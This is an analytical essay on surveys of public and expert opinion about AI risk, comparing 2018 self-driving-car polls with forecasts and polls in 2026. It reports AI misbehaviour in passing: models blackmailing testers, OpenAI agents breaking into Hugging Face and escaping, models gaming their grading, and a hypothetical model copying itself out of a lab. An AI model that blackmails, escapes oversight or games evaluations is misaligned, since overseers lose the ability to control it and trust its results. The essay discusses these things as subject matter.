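In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Shortly before and shortly after the crash, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, asked American drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Most of the AI episodes lack a repeated question like this about the technology involved. The survey figures come from Korosec (2018), *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, and AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*.

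| AAA survey | Too afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, a few weeks after the crash | 73% |
| Published March 2019 | 71% |

According to Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars Still Scare a Majority of Americans*, the April survey reached 1,014 people by phone and had a margin of error of four points. If the December survey was about as precise, the margin for the change between them was 5.7 points, so the ten-point rise was very unlikely to be due to chance. Fear rose most among millennials, from 49% to 64%. Almost a year after the crash, the share who were afraid had fallen by only two points, well within the margin of error. At least in this case, a large rise in fear followed a frightening event and did not fade within months.

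The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research body linked to the club, added questions on self-driving cars to its yearly online survey in 2018, too late to measure the rise in fear. Its *Public Understanding and Perception of Automated Vehicles, United States, 2018–2020* (2022) also found only marginal changes in attitudes over those two years. Fear had apparently either settled at a new level or returned to an old one.

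The headlines gave too little attention to the second possibility. Fewer drivers were afraid after Herzberg's death than in early 2017, when the figure was 78%. It had fallen 15 points in less than a year, to 63% in December, with no event as obvious as the crash to explain the change, so a ten-point rise could also happen without one. The AAA's view was that the crash undid a year of growing confidence. But December's figure may have been unusually low, in which case part of the rise would have happened anyway. There were too few surveys before the crash to tell which explanation is right.

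Other accidents happened around the time of Herzberg's death in Tempe. Insurance Journal (2018) noted that the driver of a Tesla Model X had died in a crash in California the same month, and that General Motors had reported six collisions involving its self-driving vehicles the previous autumn. These events could also explain the rise, but unlike the alternative explanations to Sydney in 2023, they were nearly all bad news about the same technology. It is reasonable to attribute much of the rise to the accidents together, though no one can say how much each contributed.

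A Brookings survey after the deaths found that 21% of adult internet users were inclined to ride in a self-driving car and 61% were not. Brookings described support as down a bit from other surveys over the past year. Those surveys had used different samples and questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change in opinion, for the same reason that comparing Monmouth's AI poll with Rethink Priorities' is.

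The Tempe crash was probably more frightening than the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. A named woman died, and anyone who crosses a road could imagine being in her place. In the AAA's survey, 63% of American adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle. In the breach, a company lost some credentials and internal data. The AAA also asked about riding in the kind of machine that had just killed someone, while the pollsters of September 2026 mostly asked whether AI as a whole was good or bad. A question about letting an AI agent run unsupervised on one's own computer, asked in June and again in August, would have been a closer match.

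Personal experience may also explain some of the difference. In 2018 very few Americans had ever sat in a driverless car, so they relied almost entirely on the news. *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that people whose cars already had features such as automatic braking were 68% more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars, although people who distrust the technology may also avoid buying it. By 2026 many Americans had used a chatbot dozens of times without serious harm, and they could weigh that experience against a story about a server they had never heard of.

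## Did experts change their minds?

AI experts changed their minds a good deal between 2016 and 2026, but mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. Surveys show much less change in how dangerous they thought it would be. The clearest shifts followed gains in what AI could do. The evidence has a gap, because the best panel of experts answered questions about catastrophic risk a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its next survey was about the benefits of AI.

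### Which experts?

Machine-learning researchers are the easiest group to sample, because conferences publish lists of speakers and authors. AI Impacts used such lists to find the 2,778 people who answered the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). But researchers choose whether to reply, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarmism.

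Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock works, includes them in a panel alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's superforecasters qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament, and the rest through their accuracy on a public forecasting site. Their skill at predicting events such as next year's elections may not carry over to predicting AI in 2100.

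Nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers, so surveys tend to reach those who attend the field's events. People also usually enter the field because they are worried about AI, so their high estimates of the risk are partly due to who joins.

Staff at AI labs know about unreleased models, but outsiders mostly hear from those who resign or sign public statements. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking for tools to slow automated AI research, had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies. The number of employees who read it and declined to sign is unknown.

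The choice of group matters enormously, as these median estimates show.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Published machine-learning researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Experts on the forecasting panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 2% |
| Sceptics in a 2023 debate, mostly superforecasters | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
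| Worried specialists in the same debate | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the questions differ, but the last two groups answered the same question, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. If a survey recruited a few more worried specialists than it had the year before, it could easily record a large apparent change of opinion even though nobody had changed their mind.

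### Published researchers: sooner, but no more dangerous

AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked 296 conference speakers a similar question in late 2019, after OpenAI had withheld the larger versions of GPT-2. Its definition was slightly easier to meet because it required machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks rather than every task.

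| Survey | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of such machines |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

GPT-2 had no visible effect on this forecast. The only researchers surveyed in both 2016, before GPT-2, and 2019 moved their forecast for human-level machines later, from 2062 to 2076. This shift is weak evidence about alarm, since a researcher could have worried a lot about fake news without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

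In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers forecast human-level AI 13 years earlier than they had in the previous survey, fourteen months before. Their forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. They also expected 21 of 32 nearer milestones sooner than before.

ChatGPT, Sydney, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came between these two surveys, so their effects are as hard to separate as they were in Pew's polls. The answers about risk help to separate them. If the alarming events had driven the change, researchers should have become more worried about extinction, but the median estimate of its probability was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts had found the same median in 2016 for an outcome as bad as extinction. Researchers seem to have concluded from GPT-4 that AI was advancing faster than they had thought,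 but not that it was more likely to cause extinction.

That conclusion needs some caution. People give round numbers, so someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 7% would probably still write 5%. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance also ranged from 38% to 51% depending on which version of the question they saw. Wording affects the timelines even more. The 2023 date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply was 2047, while the date for machines that can do every job was 2116, 69 years later, though a machine that can do the first could presumably do the second.

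Researchers expected advanced AI 13 years sooner but thought it no more dangerous than before, which is also a little odd, because there is less time to prepare. Perhaps they assumed the risk doesn't depend on when the technology arrives.

A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and reached a much calmer conclusion. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answered the title's question with "our survey suggests not". The two surveys may not conflict. A researcher can put extinction at 5% when asked for a number but worry day to day about bias or misinformation. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys fairly object that asking for a probability leaves out other ways of thinking about risk, but a question without numbers makes it hard to tell a slight worry from a serious one.

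There is little comparable evidence after 2023. In July 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). That October, AI Impacts answered questions about its methods on its blog but did not publish the new results.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A single survey cannot show a change in opinion, so this one is not evidence that the escaped agents or September's warnings changed researchers' minds. The surveyed researchers may also have differed from those AI Impacts reaches.

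### What the forecasting panel shows

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more useful for this purpose because the institute can question the same people again. In the summer of 2025, around the time of the blackmail disclosures, panellists estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panellists answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, starting two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

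The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expert's estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of these panellists raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so much of the movement cancelled out in the average.

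The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Most of these experts were still optimistic, whatever they thought of the blackmail tests and Mythos.

The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks from AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. So experts were more hopeful about AI than the public but also thought such an event was much more likely. Polling people only on whether AI is good or bad would miss this combination.

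The experts thought much larger disasters were far less likely. The median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. The overall estimate was 2%, which the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) repeats.

These numbers show how experts can grow more worried without any alarming episode. In *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, the average expert put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23%, though a reader disputed that summary of the answers. Suppose, to keep it simple, that progress is either slow or rapid. The overall risk is then

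$$0.23\times 5\%+0.77\times 1\%\approx 1.9\%$$

If a year of impressive new models doubled the chance of rapid progress to 46%, the risk would rise to about 2.8%, even if no model had blackmailed anyone. This calculation illustrates the reasoning but is not a forecast, because it ignores a middle scenario and combines medians as if they came from one person.

Some panellists did cite an alarming episode. Those who expected a government to restrict the release of an AI model soon took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would take the place of government action, so the same episode supported opposite forecasts. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two newer Anthropic models. (This did not settle the question, which was about the initial release.)

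The next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered the benefits of AI. Repeating the catastrophe questions in August would have been much more informative.

### A debate that hardly moved anyone

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find out why experts disagree so much. In the summer of 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. They ended far apart. Specialists put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on the project, discusses the results in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

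In April and May 2023, while GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's warning were all in the news, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were worried about it. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither side moved much towards the other. At the end, the sceptics put the risk at 0.12% and the worried group put it at 20%.

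The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But the participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

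A little arithmetic shows why. A person's present estimate should equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If a sceptic gives the finding a probability $q$, and would drop to $r$ if it never came, then

$$0.1\%=q\times 1\%+(1-q)\times r$$

Since $r$ cannot be negative, $q$ can be at most 10%. So a sceptic with these numbers is quite willing to learn from evidence, but she must already think that evaluators will probably not find such an AI. If she puts the chance that they will at 5%, their failure to find one would lower her estimate only to about 0.05%.

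The sceptics said they would react even less to a far worse event, a series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. It would have raised their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.25%. A small increase could still be reasonable, because people may respond to such disasters by restricting AI, which would make the final catastrophe less likely. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel reasoned this way, expecting warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If governments did not respond, these forecasters' estimates would be too low.

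The disagreement was mostly about the long run. When the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The institute concluded that the gap came more from different views of how the world works than from different expectations for the next few years. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as a test of the limits of this kind of debate. With 22 participants, the study is weak evidence about experts in general, but it is good evidence that intelligent people can spend weeks on the strongest opposing arguments without changing their minds.

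### What did move forecasters in 2026

The largest recent shift came after METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which had published the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, then sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

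Before this, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human researchers at a leading company before 2029. His forecast was dated 16 August, nearly four weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped. After METR's report, everyone on the team thought AI would probably replace those researchers in 2027. The escape had evidently not been enough to bring them to that view, though an escape is poor evidence about how fast AI research is going.

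Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ten days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year, again because AI was speeding up research.

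Staff of AI companies gave a similar reason in *Pacing the Frontier*. Their statement cites companies that believe they are close to automating AI research, and the danger that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It does not mention the Hugging Face breach, though the timing may have helped it collect signatures.

Experts had good reason to revise their forecasts, because most had been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, specialists had done better, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year an AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the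 survey closed, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could already complete 3.1-hour tasks at that rate.

Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but this does not show that they are also wrong about extinction. Their low estimates of extinction risk probably depended in part on expecting slower progress, though, and to that extent the estimates should now be higher.

### Paul Christiano and other witnesses

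Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has become one of the most quoted experts on the danger. Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommended a long interview with Christiano from the same month.

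Christiano's opinion deserves attention because he knows the training methods well and gives a reason that others can check. But he is one person, and he has worked on this danger for years. The same is true of Coxon and of Evan Hubinger, who backed him. Reporters seek out people who say that everyone might die, and a researcher who thinks the risk is the same as last year has nothing new to tell them. So a run of alarmed statements would appear even if the average opinion in the field had not changed.

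However, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes an academic's account of an October 2026 event held by the safety organisation FAR.AI. Some participants discussed how to stop an AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes, but the academics were averse to such speculation. Their field had earned a bad reputation in earlier decades by promising too much, and had learned to be careful.

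But academics also found it very hard to name a task that AI would surely not manage soon. Some replied that AI would soon surpass people at every cognitive task, and they "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". This is also one person's impression, but it suggests that an expert can accept a startling forecast without feeling much alarm, which a survey of timelines would not show.

### Can an event persuade people by itself?

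The adversarial debate assumed that both sides could agree in advance on what future evidence would count. Gwern, who called a warning shot a conclusion rather than a fact, doubts that this works. He argues that people who say they will worry about AI after a warning shot are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. He expects an AI's failed attempt at harm to look clumsy or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent, but nobody has the same assurance about AI. He adds that investigators of industrial accidents usually find many earlier warnings that people ignored because nothing bad followed.

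He is right about the circularity, but too quick to dismiss the comfort people take from near misses. If each of five nuclear near misses had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of surviving them all would have been about 3%, so survival is good evidence that the danger was lower. If each had carried a 10% chance, the chance of surviving all five would have been 59%. Surviving a run of near misses can therefore rule out an extreme risk, but the remaining risk may still be unacceptable.

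A campaigner on the Effective Altruism Forum agrees that the meaning of an event is not obvious from the event alone, but thinks that people can learn beforehand how to interpret one. The campaigner imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. In this scenario, only people who already understood the danger would recognise what had happened. The campaigner became alarmed after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, which is another case of alarm caused by a capability rather than an incident.

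A commenter on LessWrong was more hopeful that a clear enough case should change minds, such as developers catching a model copying itself out of their computers, or getting round security in a way that only a wish to escape could explain.

The Hugging Face breach was a rough test of all three views. Gwern's predictions matched some people's reactions. MetaFilter users had joked about Sydney within hours, and in 2026 Tyler Cowen apparently took comfort from how little harm the agents had done. But the privacy-forum user who admitted underestimating misaligned models drew the opposite lesson from a near miss, so such events can persuade people who weren't already convinced.

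On the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers returned to an older post about preparing for warning shots and said the breach seemed to be just what it had described. Because they already had a framework, they recognised the event at once, which fits the campaigner's theory, but they probably had little left to learn from it. Engagious's focus groups are a better test because the story was new to most participants, but the script also explained why it mattered. To separate the effect of the story from that of the explanation, a researcher would have to give half the participants the story alone.

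The breach does not settle the commenter's claim either, because the models were trying to solve a test and a wish to escape was not the only explanation. It would be much harder to find another explanation if a model copied itself out of a laboratory when no task called for it. The commenter worried that by the time a model could do that, it might be too late for the evidence to help.

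## Do alarming episodes make people more cynical?

By September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll had found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but Landymore had reported that only 26% of respondents in Politico's poll thought those leaders were giving their existential warnings as a marketing stunt. Without earlier results for the same questions, these figures can't show that alarming episodes have made people more cynical. On similar questions that pollsters had asked before, distrust had grown before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos and before OpenAI's agents escaped.

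### Distrust is not disbelief

People who call the public cynical about AI may mean that the public believes the danger is not real, that those who warn of it are serving their own interests, or that AI companies will not deal with it responsibly. Only the first belief conflicts with fear of AI. A warning may be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so someone can suspect the motives of those who warn about AI, doubt that AI companies will act responsibly, and still fear the technology.

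Many Americans are evidently both distrustful and afraid. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must have given both answers. That is at least 64% of those who were concerned about human survival.

Most distrustful people did not oppose safety rules either. In the same poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. So at most about one in eight distrustful adults could have opposed the standards.

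### Can a warning be an advertisement?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public in trillion-dollar offerings. Investors will pay such prices only if they think AI is extraordinarily powerful, as a technology that could end civilisation would be. Customers might also reason, he jokes, that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can handle their work emails. Jacob Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that it can be "both alarmist and advertising", and that it is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

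Sam Altman's complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" implied that Anthropic was spreading fear on purpose, and the theory that OpenAI staged the Hugging Face breach also implies intent. Serazio's argument is more plausible because it does not require anyone to lie. For the same reason, it is not evidence against the danger, and he accepts that the risks may be real.

How much a self-interested warning should count depends on how likely the company was to give it anyway. Suppose that a reader puts the chance of a serious danger at 20%. She thinks that a company would issue a warning with 90% probability if the danger was serious, and with 60% probability if it was not, because of the publicity. After the warning, her estimate should be

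$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.6}\approx 0.27$$

If she thought that a company with nothing serious to report would issue a warning only 10% of the time, her estimate would rise to 69%. Suspicion of motives can therefore remove most of a warning's effect. If she thought companies were equally likely to warn in either case, her estimate would stay at 20%. A warning would make her less worried only if she held the odd belief that companies warn more often when there is no danger.

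It is also unclear how well fear sells AI. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reported that their themes were entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If the prospect of extinction attracted ordinary customers, one would expect companies to use it in their advertisements.

Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggests that AI chief executives' warnings appeal to investors and big business customers but frighten consumers. Talk of danger also supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which is convenient for those companies. But several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. In an NBC News poll cited in the article, only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. The article also allows that the executives may simply be honest.

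However, most of the warnings that Axios collected were about jobs and social upheaval, not extinction. Warnings about jobs may appeal to an employer, because a product that can replace office workers could save him their wages. Extinction warnings are a much less natural sales pitch because the benefit to him is less obvious, though they can still impress him indirectly, as Serazio argues.

Alarming news also hurts the companies. The Hugging Face breach led to a report to law enforcement and a pause in OpenAI's training, and Anthropic's test results turned some users against Claude Opus 4. The US government also suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. It may have had other reasons, but officials are unlikely to ignore a company that describes its own product as dangerous.

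Such drawbacks make it less likely that a company would invent an alarming episode, but it could still gain overall if a large investment outweighed a lost customer or brief trouble with regulators. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion, after publishing more alarming test results than most of its rivals. Its investors may have been impressed by the danger, or they may have tolerated it because they liked the product.

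The evidence on whether alarming episodes put people off using AI is mixed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, so the blackmail headlines did not stop people from taking up AI. But in the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share who used AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July. That fall is larger than the margin of error, even after allowing for weighting. It occurred in every age group, including people over 65, so school holidays are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Annenberg did not ask why people had cut back. They may have been reacting to Mythos or the quarrel over data centres, or they may have had reasons unrelated to the news.

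### Ng's complaint that people believed the hype

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes much the same motive to AI companies but thinks their warnings damage the industry. In *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*, Ng writes that leading companies have exaggerated the danger to make their technology seem powerful, for example by comparing it to nuclear weapons. He also blames journalists, complaining that television coverage of the blackmail test made the behaviour seem spontaneous. He cites a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. In China, 10% rejected it and 54% embraced it. He argues that such distrust slows adoption, blocks data centres and makes hostile laws more likely.

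Ng complains that "a significant fraction of the public" took the hype seriously, which is nearly the opposite of saying that alarms make people cynical. If people had dismissed the hype as marketing, they might have thought worse of the companies, but they would have had no reason to fear the end of the world.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) provides a rough test of how much of the public's dislike of AI comes from worry about human control of it. In June 2025, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. Pew asked half of the sample to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who rated the risks high or very high, 27% said AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned false or unreliable information, and 17% worried about human control of AI. So only about 10% of all adults (17% of 57%)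 both gave one of these ratings and mentioned control.

Even that 10% may not have gotten the idea from AI companies. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at Pew, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a notable share of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. On this evidence, Ng overestimates how much talk of catastrophe has contributed to AI's unpopularity, though people may not know what has influenced them, and the survey came more than a year before the warnings of September 2026. Ng's company teaches people to use AI and would benefit if they trusted it more, but his commercial interest is no better an argument against him than Anthropic's is against Anthropic.

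### How many people think the warnings are hype?

Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans to think about "all you have heard and read" about AI and say whether those accounts presented AI as a bigger deal than it really is, as a smaller deal, or about right. Of all adults, 21% chose "bigger", 36% "smaller" and 36% "about right". The 21% is often described as the share of Americans who think the media exaggerate AI, including in the summary of Wiblin's interview with Yam, but Pew's question did not mention the media.

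The question did not mention danger either. Someone tired of hearing that AI would cure cancer could have chosen "bigger" while worrying a great deal about his job. When Pew asked people in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they heard "AI", about three in ten named chatbots and only about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Some of the 21% probably just thought chatbots were less impressive than people say.

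Pew's question about AI's risks is a better measure of disbelief. In the same survey, which began less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed the blackmail test, only 6% of adults rated AI's risks to society as low or very low. Many of the others were presumably thinking of cheating at school or false information rather than rogue AI, so some of them may still have dismissed the blackmail story.

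Of these figures, only Politico's 26% directly measures suspicion about existential warnings. It is hard to interpret because Landymore reports neither the exact question nor the other answers. The remaining 74% may include people who thought the leaders were partly sincere, suspected a different motive, or had no idea. Another question in the poll, on the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, better supports Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying." According to *Anket*, an account of the poll by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, 17% thought such destruction almost certain, 20% considered the risk seriously high, and a third considered it moderate.

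According to Landymore, 22% of respondents saw a very small risk or none. Even if all of them were among the 26% who thought the warnings were a stunt, the remaining 4% suspected a stunt without dismissing the danger. The share who held both views could be anywhere from 4% to 26%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Politico could cross-tabulate the two questions from its own data to show how many Americans share Serazio's view that a warning can be both an advertisement and true.

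The 21% figure from 2025 and the 26% figure from 2026 come from different questions, so the increase is not evidence that cynicism grew. The earlier question was about AI in general, and the later one was about the motives of particular people, asked during a public argument over those motives.

### Was distrust already growing?

The table shows the closest questions pollsters have asked more than once. The Democratic figure for 2024 follows from the 20-point rise Pew reports.

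| Share of US adults who | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that those leading AI development do not represent their interests (Quinnipiac) | 37%, April 2025 | 47%, March 2026 | +10 |
| Say that businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI (Quinnipiac) | 73%, April 2025 | 76%, March 2026 | +3 |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Pew) | 62%, 2024 | 67%, February 2026 | +5 |
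| – Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| – Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |

The ten-point rise in the first row is too large to be chance. Quinnipiac reports a margin of error of 3.3 points for the March poll, including the effect of weighting. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin for the rise is 4.6 points. The three-point change in the second row is within its margin.

But in the first row, few people seem to have lost trust. The share who thought the leaders of AI development represented their interests was 5% both times, while the share who did not know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. Most of the new critics had apparently formed an opinion for the first time.

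The blackmail disclosures came between these two polls, but jobs are a more likely reason for the change. Over the same eleven months, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. People who think AI companies want to automate their work will say the companies do not represent their interests, whether or not they believe what the companies publish about blackmail. The second poll ended in March 2026, too early for Mythos or the escaped agents to have affected the result.

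A more relevant Pew question asks whether people are confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, 59% had little or no confidence, according to The Next Web (2026). Gottfried and colleagues say concern about the government is "ticking up" but do not say this about companies.

However, Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies, whereas the parties did not differ meaningfully two years earlier. If the total stayed roughly level, Republicans must have become more confident and Democrats less. An alarming episode could have that effect if only Democrats took it seriously, and liberals did become more afraid of extinction over these years while conservatives did not.

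A simpler explanation is that people trust institutions more when their own party is in power. Republicans' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose after Donald Trump returned to office, while Democrats' fell sharply. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. This split over government existed two months before the blackmail disclosure. By then, many AI executives had become visibly friendly with Trump, and some Democrats may have extended their distrust of him to the companies.

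Pew found 59% of respondents distrustful in February 2026 and Quinnipiac found 74% in September, but the questions differ too much to show that trust fell by 15 points in seven months. Pew asked about companies and responsible development, while Quinnipiac asked about "leaders", and many people trust a product more than the person who sells it. Gallup repeated its question about businesses that use AI and found a fall in trust that was within the margin of error.

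Many people who distrust AI leaders know very little about them. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, published a poll of about 1,800 people in which 26% had a favourable opinion of Sam Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had none. By comparison, 49% had an unfavourable opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and only 18% had none. Much of the distrust therefore probably comes from what people already thought of technology executives, some of whom became unpopular long before they sold AI.

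### Do repeated alarms wear out?

Concern, as measured by Pew's main tracking question, jumped in 2023 and then barely moved through three more years of alarms. This pattern is consistent with habituation but doesn't establish it, because habituation requires a strong reaction to an early episode, and no poll isolates the reaction to Sydney.

The series is evidence against the stronger claim that repeated alarms make people relax, since concern was as high in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023. Americans could also still become more worried, as Quinnipiac and Gallup both found them more negative about AI in the spring of 2026 than a year earlier.

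People have not become noticeably bored with AI either. In Pew's surveys, the share who had heard or read a lot about it rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Yam told Wiblin that she felt "a little saturated" by AI headlines and had half expected the public to call it overhyped, but "bigger deal than it really is" was the least popular answer.

The best comparison of individual warnings is between two resignation posts, Coxon's and Jan Leike's nearly identical one of May 2024. Coxon's got many times more views, though it should have done worse if audiences had been tiring of researchers who resign with a warning. This is only one pair, and other news in the year Coxon resigned may have made readers more receptive. Still, repeated alarms can evidently increase interest as well as reduce it.

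Most of the public may not have followed the alarms closely enough to tire of them. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups, for example, had not heard of the Hugging Face breach. People who have followed every episode since GPT-2 are more likely to have grown used to them. Serazio sees the repetition as a reason for suspicion. He begins his article by describing rogue AI, anxious experts and calls for a pause, then reveals that he is talking about 2023.

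People can have good reason to react less to repeated warnings, even if they haven't become cynical. If a company says in May that its models might be dangerous and says so again in June, the second statement adds little information, because whatever led the company to make the first would probably lead it to make the second. A reader who was alarmed in May and doesn't react in June may be just as worried as before. A new kind of evidence, such as a real break-in after two years of laboratory tests, should still affect her. Pollsters would therefore need to measure both how worried people are and how much they react to each episode, but so far they have mostly measured worry.

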